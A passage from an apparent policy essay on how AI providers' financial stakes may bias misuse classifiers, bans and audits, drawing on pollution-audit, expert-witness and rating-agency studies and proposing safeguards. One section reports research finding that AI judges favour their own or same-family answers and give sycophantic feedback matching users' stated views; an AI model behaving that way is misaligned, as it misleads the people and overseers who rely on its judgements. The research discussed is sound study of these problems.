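Article 14 of the Digital Services Act requires companies, including search engines as well as platforms, to be "diligent, objective and proportionate" when they enforce terms that restrict what users provide. A provider that set a stricter threshold for customers whose bans cost it less would have trouble calling that objective. ChatGPT's auditors will have to check compliance with this article. Approved researchers can also request data from very large services under the Act to study serious risks, including risks to users' rights. If the audits and data requests extend to ordinary chats, they could produce the first outside evidence on whether a provider's interests affect its enforcement.

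If ordinary chats count as hosting, Article 18 would also require a provider to alert the authorities promptly once it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life. That is close to what the Tumbler Ridge families say OpenAI should have done. Because the duty depends on what the provider knows, it could give companies a reason not to look for such information.

Users in the United States have none of these European rights. No US rule described here requires an AI provider to tell a banned customer what they did wrong, or to prove it before keeping the customer's money.

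## Experiments on auditors, expert witnesses and AI judges with a stake

OpenAI will choose and pay the auditors who check ChatGPT under EU law. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat also chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution, and economists ran a randomised trial there to test the effects of changing that arrangement.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler smoke, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate.

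Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors often didn't take all the readings they reported.

Their trial covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, in and around Gujarat's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly chose 233 of the plants for a new system, while the other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. Under the new system, they assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, independently repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors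 whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges back-checked some plants still under the old system, without warning their auditors. For soot and dust, these auditors had reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but the back-checks found 59% above it. Honest measurement errors would not have bunched just below the limit, yet nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the back-checks.

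The table covers all the pollutants and is calculated from the paper's estimates.

| System | Auditors' readings within the limit | Back-checks within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant hires the auditor | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come just from attracting more honest auditors.

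The plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants. The exact size is uncertain because a few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

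The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, probably because the regulator mainly penalized the worst polluters. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was slightly above the limit, but in more than 70% where it was over ten times the limit. An accurate audit of an AI provider's classifier might similarly change little unless a regulator, court or customer acted on the result.

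### Why the trial can't show which part worked

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they expected some to fail on their own. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors known to be lenient get more work even when someone checks a fifth of the readings. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks them, they can keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers. If auditors are randomly assigned but paid the old price, they can't afford to take the measurements.

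Accuracy pay began only in the second year, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants in the new system then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, while reports from the other plants stayed roughly flat. This is consistent with the bonus making auditors more honest, but that interpretation assumes nothing else changed for those plants at the same time. Back-checks may also have helped by themselves, since auditors of plants under the old system reported more accurately after a recent back-check.

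A tech company that copied only one part of the package therefore couldn't count on the 80% improvement. The EU's ban on result-based fees, for example, covers only a small part of it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues) predicts that auditors chosen by the companies they audit will be lenient to win repeat work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for urgent research into other ways to pay AI auditors.

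Gujarat's audits may also have been unusually bad. Duflo and colleagues say auditors have more reason to protect their reputations in a market with only a few large firms, but that this hasn't been enough in the United States. They followed the plants for only two years, and back-checkers could eventually start colluding with auditors. They estimate costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300, but call these numbers "far from definitive". The results convinced Gujarat to require random assignment and double-checking in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*.

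### Expert witnesses who scored the same files

The people who tune misuse classifiers probably believe they are objective, unlike an auditor who knowingly makes up a reading. Experiments on well-meaning professionals may therefore be a better guide to their behavior than cases of deliberate fabrication.

Some US states can keep a sex offender locked up after his sentence ends if a court decides he is still dangerous. The prosecution and the defence often hire their own psychologists, and studies of real cases found that these experts' scores tended to favour whoever had hired them. Lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them, as Murrie and Boccaccini (2014) point out in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, so these studies don't prove that being hired changes an expert's mind.

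To separate the two explanations, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues ran the experiment in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in return for some paid consulting, and 108 took part. A lawyer told a random half that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. Everyone then scored the same offenders' files. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the lawyer spent only 15 minutes with each expert and that four of them guessed what was going on.

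On a checklist of psychopathic traits, the prosecution's experts scored the main three offenders about three points higher, on average, than the defence's experts did. In 29% of all possible pairings of a prosecution expert with a defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher. Ordinary disagreement would produce a gap that large in that direction less than 3% of the time. The largest difference between the two sides in the study was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the sides did not differ.

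The gap was smaller on the Static-99, a more standardised test, which suggests that clear scoring rules leave less room for bias, though they didn't eliminate it. Bias also seems to depend on how clear the evidence is. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes another study, of experts who evaluated child witnesses. The researchers concluded that experts may be more likely to favour the side that hired them when the evidence isn't blatantly flawed. A financial stake in a classifier likewise matters only in borderline cases.

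Not every expert was biased, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, but the experts were poor judges of who was. When the researchers later sent them their scores, public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the ones vulnerable to bias, and older experts suspected younger ones. An AI provider could likewise be sincere but wrong when it says that its safety staff don't think about revenue.

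The experiment measured the effect of loyalty more than the effect of money. Both sides paid the same fee, and the lawyer gave each expert a pep talk for his side. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much larger the bias would have been if the experts had earned more for a favourable score.

Later studies have found weaker or inconsistent effects. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 people a summary of a German child abuse case and asked how credible the child's statement was. The participants had some training in such assessments, but more than half were still students. Those working for the defence rated the statement about as credible as those working for the alleged victim's side or the court, but they emphasised evidence against the child more than those on the alleged victim's side did.

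Half the participants also used a technique from intelligence analysis, listing the possible explanations in a table and checking each piece of evidence against all of them. This made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they chose. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but most earlier attempts to reduce this bias by having people consider other explanations had also failed. A provider therefore probably can't fix a conflict of interest by giving its reviewers a more structured form.

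### Bias without intent

People who are trying to be fair can still lean towards their own side. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this process "moral seduction" and argue that professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but the setup was weak because the auditors only imagined being hired, and the consent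 form's title, "Auditor independence and bias", would have put most people on their guard.

The second experiment used real money. In each of 28 groups, a buyer and a seller, each with an agent, negotiated over a company. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the researchers their honest estimates of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of the $14 million that a panel of experts had chosen. On average, sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

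The agents knew that their role had affected them, but not how much. Buyers' agents thought the role had lowered their estimates by about $0.1 million, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the experts'.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference to this private bias. Some got a flat fee, some got more if their client got a better price, and some hoped the client would reward them with future business. In the third experiment, all the agents got a flat fee, and sellers' agents still gave higher values than buyers' agents, $16.5 million compared with $11.3 million.

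Moore and colleagues conclude that being on someone's side influenced private beliefs more than pay did. They may be right, but the second experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and pay scheme, so it could easily have missed a real effect of pay. The agents could also earn only a few extra dollars, which makes them a poor model for a company that could save millions by deciding that a user was malicious.

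These results seem to conflict with those from Gujarat, where a package built around incentives greatly reduced false reports. One explanation is that much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, and it is easier for people to stop lying when they no longer gain from it than to correct a bias they underestimate. The Gujarat package also stopped plants from choosing their auditors, so it may have weakened the auditors' loyalty as well as changing their pay.

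An AI provider might therefore need to do more than remove bonuses tied to bans or revenue. A reviewer with a fixed salary still works for the company, and may have read a legal claim against it before opening the user's chats.

People may judge a case differently if they learn which side they are on before reading it. In 1995 Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues had pairs of people negotiate a settlement over a road accident, with one person acting for each side. When they learned their side before reading the case, 28% of pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they learned it afterwards. This supports having reviewers judge a conversation before they know whether anyone is suing.

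### Garages and rating agencies

Experiments show that a conflict of interest can change people's judgements, but the experiments usually last a few hours and involve small sums. Studies of real markets cover many years and larger sums, but researchers usually can't assign the conflict at random.

Private garages in New York State test cars' emissions and depend on drivers for business. Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce and colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests from more than 11,000 testing sites. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Competition therefore raised the cost to a garage of failing a car (k), much as it raises k for AI providers. Garages don't choose their locations at random, so some of the pattern could reflect differences between neighbourhoods.

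Pierce and Jason Snyder (2008) found that inspectors who worked at several garages adjusted their pass rates to match each garage. An employer's habits can evidently affect how the same person decides, which would be a reason to examine how a provider manages its review team as well as whom it hires.

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely companies are to repay their debts, and the companies usually pay for the ratings. Until 1974, Standard & Poor's charged investors instead. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie (2012) compared its ratings with those of Moody's, which was already charging the companies. Before 1974, Standard & Poor's rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging the companies too. Standard & Poor's raised its ratings mainly where it could expect higher fees or where the borrower was weaker, which is where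 a conflict of interest should have the most effect.

More recent evidence points the same way. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, where the companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Duflo and colleagues also cite a study of a single agency in which the team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-oriented team that issued them.

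In both markets, the conflict of interest made the judge more lenient towards the paying customer. We can infer little from this about an AI provider facing a lawsuit, for which the insurance cases are a better guide.

### AI models as judges

Companies also use AI models to review other automated decisions, and Microsoft may use one to check flagged accounts. Researchers have mostly studied how such models grade written answers, but some of the biases they found could also affect how the models judge users.

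Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) had language models compare summaries of news articles, including summaries the models had written. The models tended to prefer their own, even when people thought the summaries were equally good. Training a model to better recognise its own writing also made it favour that writing more.

An AI judge that prefers its own answers isn't necessarily biased, since a good model's answers may be better. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore used questions with checkable answers, such as maths and coding problems. Strong models usually preferred their own answers because those answers were right. When their own answers were wrong, however, stronger models were more likely than weaker ones to prefer them anyway. Having the judge reason at length before deciding reduced this tendency.

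The favouritism can extend to other models from the same company. Evangelia Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared AI judges' scores with human scores for more than 5,000 answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in their families.

Models can also favour the views of whoever is instructing them. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants for comments on pieces of writing. The comments were more positive when the user claimed to like the piece and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it. An AI reviewer might respond in the same way to instructions that reveal what the company hopes to find. If a lawyer asks a model to "identify the user's attempts to evade safeguards", it will probably find more of them than if the lawyer asks whether there were any.

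All of these experiments used models at least a year old, and newer models may behave differently. None of the experiments involved a judge run by a person or company that stood to gain or lose money from its decisions. They show that AI judges can be biased, but not that a provider's financial interests bias them.

Favouritism within a family of models could still help a provider financially. After an injury, the company may ask one of its models whether the user deceived the chatbot or the chatbot's safeguards failed. A model that overrates its own family's answers might blame the user too often. None of the studies above tested this, but researchers could easily do so by giving the same transcripts to models from several companies and hiding which chatbot wrote the answers.

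Testing the effect of money would require an experiment on the people who build classifiers. Suppose 200 engineers each tune the same classifier on the same labelled conversations, and the researchers tell a random half that every flag earns their employer money. If those engineers chose lower thresholds for flagging, or spent less time fixing wrong flags, the difference would be due to the stake. The employer could be fictional, as the prosecution and defence were in Murrie's experiment.

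### What carries over to a fixed classifier

A human expert can change their mind on learning who is paying, but a classifier with fixed settings that reads only the text of a request can't. Such a classifier would have scored the same request identically the day before and the day after Anthropic began charging for refused biology requests.

The money would have to influence the classifier through the people who build and run it, so the experiments on auditors and expert witnesses are relevant to all of them. But a biased choice of threshold reaches further than a biased expert witness, who affects one case at a time, because it affects every user whose score falls near the threshold.

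Classifiers that use account data could treat big customers differently without anyone making a new decision. An investigator could easily test for this by running the same 10,000 requests through the classifier twice, changing only how much the customer spends. If the results differed consistently, spending would be the cause. Murrie and colleagues had to deceive more than 100 people to make a similar comparison, and Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that forensic experts would "never believe us again". Investigators can repeat the test on a classifier as often as they like, as long as the provider keeps the old versions and gives them access.

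Running a classifier again can show that it is consistent, but not that it is right. The back-checkers in Gujarat could measure pollution with instruments, but no instrument measures intent, so a back-check of an intent label has to rely on other people's judgement. If half of the difficult prompts that Ferrao and colleagues collected were harmful, the agreement they found would mean that two people disagree on about 225 of every 1,000.

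A classifier that disagreed with a back-checker that often might therefore be no worse than a second person. The direction of the disagreements is more informative. If the classifier were harsher than the back-checker in 110 cases and more lenient in 115, there would be little sign of bias. If it were harsher in 180 and more lenient in 45, it would clearly be harsher on users overall, though perhaps only because the provider had set a low threshold for flagging for safety reasons. Money would be a more likely explanation if the imbalance were much larger for users whose flags benefit the provider, such as those with a lot of prepaid credit to lose.

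## Safeguards for a monitor with a stake in the outcome

The surest way to keep a customer's prepaid credit from influencing a ban is to stop the provider from keeping the money if it bans the customer. That can't remove every conflict, because the provider will still care whether its largest customers stay.

### Taking away the gain

A provider can avoid gaining from finding misuse by not charging for refused requests and not withholding a refund or an indemnity because of a flag alone. In the threshold formula, g then falls to zero, and the threshold in the earlier example returns from 0.05 to 0.10. The billing part is workable, because Anthropic didn't charge for refusals that came before any output from June to September 2026, and it still doesn't in cybersecurity.

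Anthropic started charging for refusals again partly to disrupt attackers, but a charge deters attackers no matter who gets the money. A provider could make the first 100 refusals a month free, charge for the rest and give the proceeds to a fund for outside audits. A vaccine researcher with 30 refusals would owe nothing. Since even 10,000 short requests cost only about $50, the provider would still have to rely mainly on rate limits and bans to stop attackers. It would also pay to process the free refusals, and would probably recover that cost through slightly higher prices.

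Refunds are harder to get right because a provider that has to return $5,000 of credit whenever it bans a developer may hesitate to ban a real attacker. A third party could hold the credit until the dispute is over, then return it if the customer is innocent or give it to victims or the audit fund if the customer is guilty. The provider would lose the $5,000 either way, so it would gain nothing by insisting on the user's guilt. It would still be better off financially if it never banned the account, and billing rules can't change that.

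A provider that offers an indemnity could pay for the customer's defence first and recover the cost later if it proves that the customer infringed on purpose. Liability insurers often do something similar when they doubt that a policy covers a claim. The provider would sometimes lose money because a dishonest customer couldn't repay it. But a small business wouldn't have to settle a copyright suit just because the provider had found old flags on its account.

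### Blocking first, blaming later

A provider has to decide within seconds whether to block a request, but can take weeks to decide whether to keep someone's money. The two decisions also call for different thresholds. A low threshold makes sense for blocking, because a false positive may delay a user by a few minutes while a false negative may lead to deaths. With $5,000 of credit, either mistake gives $5,000 to the wrong party. The formula gives a threshold of 0.5 if both mistakes are equally bad, and 0.75 if wrongly keeping the money is three times as bad as wrongly returning it.

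In the example at the start, 8% of flags were correct, or 45% after a second check. Neither figure would justify keeping anyone's money.

One safeguard is to have the provider record a block only as a precaution, which it couldn't later cite as proof of intent. Before the provider could keep a user's credit, refuse an indemnity or blame the user for an injury, a person would have to review the whole conversation and make a separate finding of intent. The provider would carry the burden of proof, as US banks do for disputed transfers.

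Reviewing these accounts takes a lot of staff time. If 1% of the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 had money at stake, and each took an hour to review, the company would need more than 100 full-time reviewers. It could save time by returning small balances without a review.

The more serious worry is that reviewers will simply approve what the classifier found, as Cigna's doctors apparently did. To prevent this, the provider could hide the classifier's score from them, mix in conversations it never flagged, and not tell them whether anyone is suing. The unflagged conversations would also test the reviewers. If they found malicious intent about as often in those as in the flagged ones, their findings would be unreliable.

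A higher standard of proof will let some wrongdoers recover their credit. At a threshold of 0.75, a user who is 70% likely to be malicious gets the credit back. That seems tolerable because the user still loses access to the model.

### Keeping finance and lawyers at a distance

An AI provider would get the separation that the Supreme Court favoured in *Glenn* by hiding each account's spending and legal claims from the people who set thresholds, fix errors and review appeals. It would also bar finance staff from giving those people a target for bans, or a limit on lost revenue like the one in Meta's documents.

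These staff would lose some useful information, since spending can help distinguish an established security firm from an account a criminal opened yesterday. The provider could instead tell them whether it has verified the customer's identity and line of work, which is closer to what they need to know.

Lawyers are harder to exclude, because the team needs advice on privacy and on what it must report to the police. They could give that advice as general written rules and stay out of decisions about particular accounts. A provider may resist this because US courts generally protect communications with lawyers about legal advice. A review that lawyers direct after a claim may therefore stay secret, while an ordinary safety review usually won't.

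The evidence that separation works is fairly weak. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, people on a flat fee still favoured their own side. A classifier trained on old decisions that favoured big customers can also go on favouring them after the staff have changed. Executives will still set the budget for appeals, although a fixed sum for each ban would leave them less room to underfund it.

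### Records that nobody can rewrite

Health Net looked for mistakes in Patsy Bates's application only after she became expensive to insure. To prevent a similar search through old conversations, an AI provider could save each decision with its date, reason, score, threshold and classifier version. Later reviewers could add new entries but not change old ones. If someone then made a claim, the provider would have to rely on its earlier conclusion or explain what new evidence had changed its mind.

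The threshold must change because attackers adapt. The provider only has to keep the old versions so that an investigator can run them again. It could also send an outside body a daily hash of its records, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. This requires few resources and reveals nothing about users.

US law requires a company to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. But by then, the company may have deleted the conversation that would have cleared the user.

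Privacy is a strong argument against keeping everything, since most flagged users are innocent and may have told the model things they would never tell anyone else. A provider could delete a flagged conversation after a few months and keep only its hash and the decision. A user who had saved an exact copy could then prove it was genuine. Most people don't save copies, so a provider should at least offer one when it bans them.

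Stored flags also increase a provider's legal risk, as OpenAI learned from the Tumbler Ridge suits. If every provider had to keep the same records, none could gain an advantage by deleting them. But a record-keeping rule can't make a provider reach a conclusion about a user's intent, and a cautious provider might record fewer conclusions. Courts could reduce that incentive by counting careful monitoring in the provider's favour, as Arlen and Kraakman recommend for employers.

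### Notice, reasons and an outside appeal

Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), a company that sells AI subscriptions to consumers must disclose in writing, before a customer subscribes, any limits it may impose in response to the customer's conduct. It must also say whether it has discretion to reduce the quality of a feature. The rule took effect on 1 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions*, which describes it as the first AI-specific subscription law its lawyers had seen.

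If the law had applied in June, Anthropic would probably have had to tell Connecticut subscribers that it could weaken Fable 5's answers. But one general sentence in the terms might satisfy this requirement, and these provisions don't require a company to tell customers when it weakens an answer. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 5* (2026).

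A wrongly banned user needs to know which request caused the ban, which rule the provider thinks it broke, what will happen to any money, and how to appeal.

Providers worry that explaining their decisions will teach attackers what the classifier detects. Explaining a single refusal reveals little, because the attacker can already see that the request failed. Explaining a ban reveals more, because the attacker may not know which of 500 requests led to it. For bans, the provider could tell the user only the general category and show the full evidence to an outside reviewer, who would also decide whether the secrecy was justified. But an honest user would then have to argue against evidence they couldn't see, so providers should do this only for the most dangerous subjects.

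Outside appeals might not cost much. At the EU's rate of about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, Anthropic's appeals in early 2026 would have led to about 130 outside cases. Even with 100 times as many cases at $200 each, the total would be under $3 million. A small refundable deposit would discourage spammers from appealing in bulk.

Assigning the cases to certified bodies at random would keep those bodies from competing for business by favouring users.

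### Checking random samples

Rechecking a random sample of a classifier's decisions would show how often it is wrong, which appeals can't do. Someone outside the company would pick the sample after the classifier had made its decisions, so the provider couldn't take special care with the cases it expected to be checked.

Flagged cases are easy to sample, but unflagged ones are harder because missed malicious requests are rare. In the first example, the classifier caught 90% of malicious requests, and the 100 it missed were among about 989,000 unflagged requests. A random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would contain none of them about nine times out of ten.

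Checkers can do better by concentrating on requests that scored just below the threshold. Suppose half of the missed attackers are among the 5,000 highest-scoring unflagged requests. A sample of 1,000 from that group would contain about 10 attackers. Since the sample covers a fifth of the group, the checkers could estimate that the whole group contains about 50. To look for attackers with very low scores, they could send their own test requests, whose purpose they already know.

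If two people each spent 15 minutes on every case, checking 2,000 cases would take 1,000 hours. For a large provider, the money matters less than users' privacy, because strangers would read the conversations of people who are mostly innocent. OpenAI already faces a proposed class action over outside reviewers. The provider could remove names, ask for consent when people sign up and let checkers work only on its own computers. Asking for consent could skew the sample, though, because people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

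People often disagree about intent, so the overall error rate would be less informative than the difference in error rates between groups where the provider has different stakes, such as customers with and without prepaid credit. The provider should publish the error rate for each group. The groups might ask for different things, so the checkers should compare requests on the same subjects. Publication alone probably won't change much, judging by how UK payment firms responded to their published refund rates.

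### Who chooses the auditor

A back-check is less convincing if the provider hires the checker. In Gujarat, random assignment, central payment and back-checks together reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. As of late 2026, no arrangement for AI companies combines all three.

The most ambitious American proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July. It has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and is pending in committee (LegiScan, 2026). The bill would require the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. A wider group of developers would need a yearly audit,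 and the auditor's pay couldn't depend on the result.

The developer would still choose and pay the verifier, but the bill gives verifiers some reason to be strict. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the developer and the developer had failed to act. The government could also back-check a verifier's work by ordering a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a lenient verifier would seldom have to pay damages.

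King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Industry resisted an earlier draft over its "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

The main problem for wrongly flagged users is that the bill covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A verifier would worry about missed attackers and have little reason to count harmless people the classifier blocked. In the threshold formula, it would give weight to N and ignore F, so it might push the provider to flag more people.

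Congress could have the government assign each developer a verifier at random from the licensed list and pay the verifier from a fee on developers. The bill already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them. There may be too few qualified verifiers for this to work at first, and one chosen at random might not know enough about a subject such as biology. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors could fill such gaps by subcontracting or working together.

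Connecticut has enacted a smaller scheme. From July 2027 to June 2030, its consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers, each of which proposes the risks it will examine and how it will measure them. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research, a verified company sued over an injury or property damage can use its verification as evidence on the risks the verification covers, unless the company acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make required corrections. The pilot covers "other harms" as well as injuries, so a verifier could propose to measure wrongful flags, but doing well on that measure would help a company little in court.

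### Evaluators inside the companies

Some AI companies gave outside evaluators access before any law required it. In October 2026, Anthropic gave employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic can't veto their reports. Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

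Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the evidence could help other developers move faster. That is both a safety reason and a commercial one, like Anthropic's reasons for limiting Fable 5. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose how far they depended on the redacted evidence. Redactions might do less harm to an audit of misuse classifiers. A provider has good reason to hide its exact thresholds from attackers, but if, for example, it wrongly bans small customers twice as often as large ones, it has no good reason to hide that.

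Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, including by testing its safeguards. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and that Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better but didn't exist yet. That describes the problem fairly, but an evaluator with so much business at stake will struggle to look independent.

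In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive.

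One of Apollo's terms would seriously hamper an investigation of financial bias. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Employees' evidence helped customers in the insurance cases, and a company is unlikely to confirm that its staff moved a threshold to make money. Apollo may at least report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

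Evaluators may also soften their findings in the hope of a job or another invitation. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the independence standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, overlooks recent employment and pending job offers and can't address the lure of future access. Such influence is plausible, since Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, though Goodfire reportedly declined. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period before people move between auditors and AI companies, and OpenAI's protocols include one. Random assignment would also help, because a waiting period doesn't stop an evaluator from wanting to be invited back.

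### Making insurers watch the provider

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects to letting developers select and pay their verifiers and proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk loses its own money, so it has a reason to inspect the developer carefully and charge more for weak safeguards. A developer could shop around for a lenient insurer, but that insurer would bear the resulting losses.

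This is a good argument about missed attackers, but it applies much less to wrongly flagged users, because the insurer pays when a customer hurts somebody and not when a harmless customer loses an account. Like the verifiers under the FRONTIER Act, the insurer would tend to favour a lower threshold for flagging users. An insurer also can't lose more than the policy limit, so it may give too little weight to catastrophes that would cost far more.

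After an injury, the insurer would have the same reason as the provider to blame the user. In the earlier example, the provider saved $1.2 million by shifting fault to the attacker. With insurance, the insurer would save that money instead, and it would probably have more experience arguing such cases. If the policy excluded deliberate misuse, the insurer could avoid paying anything. A compulsory scheme should therefore ban that exclusion and let a court or an outside reviewer decide intent.

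| Arrangement | Who chooses the checker | Does it check for wrongly flagged users? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | No, only catastrophic risk | Bill in committee |
| Connecticut pilot | The developer, from up to five approved verifiers | Only if a verifier proposes it | Law, starting July 2027 |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No, it assesses risks from the models | Practice |
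| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | No, they study how models behave | Practice, as a pilot |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer chooses its insurer | No, the insurer pays for injuries | Proposal |

### One wrongly flagged developer

Suppose a freelance developer with $5,000 of prepaid credit asks for a script that tries thousands of passwords against a client's login page, a test the client has approved. The classifier blocks the request, and the provider bans her after nine more flags that week.

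With every safeguard in place, she pays nothing for the refusals and a third party holds her credit. The ban notice lists the requests that caused it. A reviewer who can't see her spending reads the conversations and wrongly upholds the ban. She appeals to an outside body and sends it the client's email approving the test. Three weeks after the ban, the body overturns it and she gets her credit back.

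Four months later a criminal breaks into the client's website, and the client sues the provider. The provider's lawyers find the ten flags and would like to argue that the developer was the attacker. They still can, but an outside body is on record as having cleared her before the break-in, so they need new evidence. Meanwhile, back-checkers draw one of her flags in a random sample and mark it as wrong. If they find many more wrong flags on small accounts, an auditor the provider didn't choose will ask why.

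| What protects her | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No charge for the refusals | Practice at Anthropic for cybersecurity, if the refusal comes before any output |
| A third party holds her credit | Proposal |
| Notice of which requests caused the ban | Proposal in the US; EU law requires reasons for stored content, but its reach over chats is disputed |
| Review by a person | Practice in some cases; EU law gives a right to it for significant automated decisions |
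| A reviewer who can't see the score, her spending or any claim | Proposal |
| Outside appeal | Proposal in the US; law for EU online platforms, doubtful for private chats |
| Records from before the lawsuit | US law once the provider expects a suit; before that, a proposal |
| Random back-checks, with error rates by financial effect | Proposal |
| An auditor the provider neither picks nor pays | Proposal; ChatGPT's EU audits begin in 2027, but OpenAI picks and pays the auditor |

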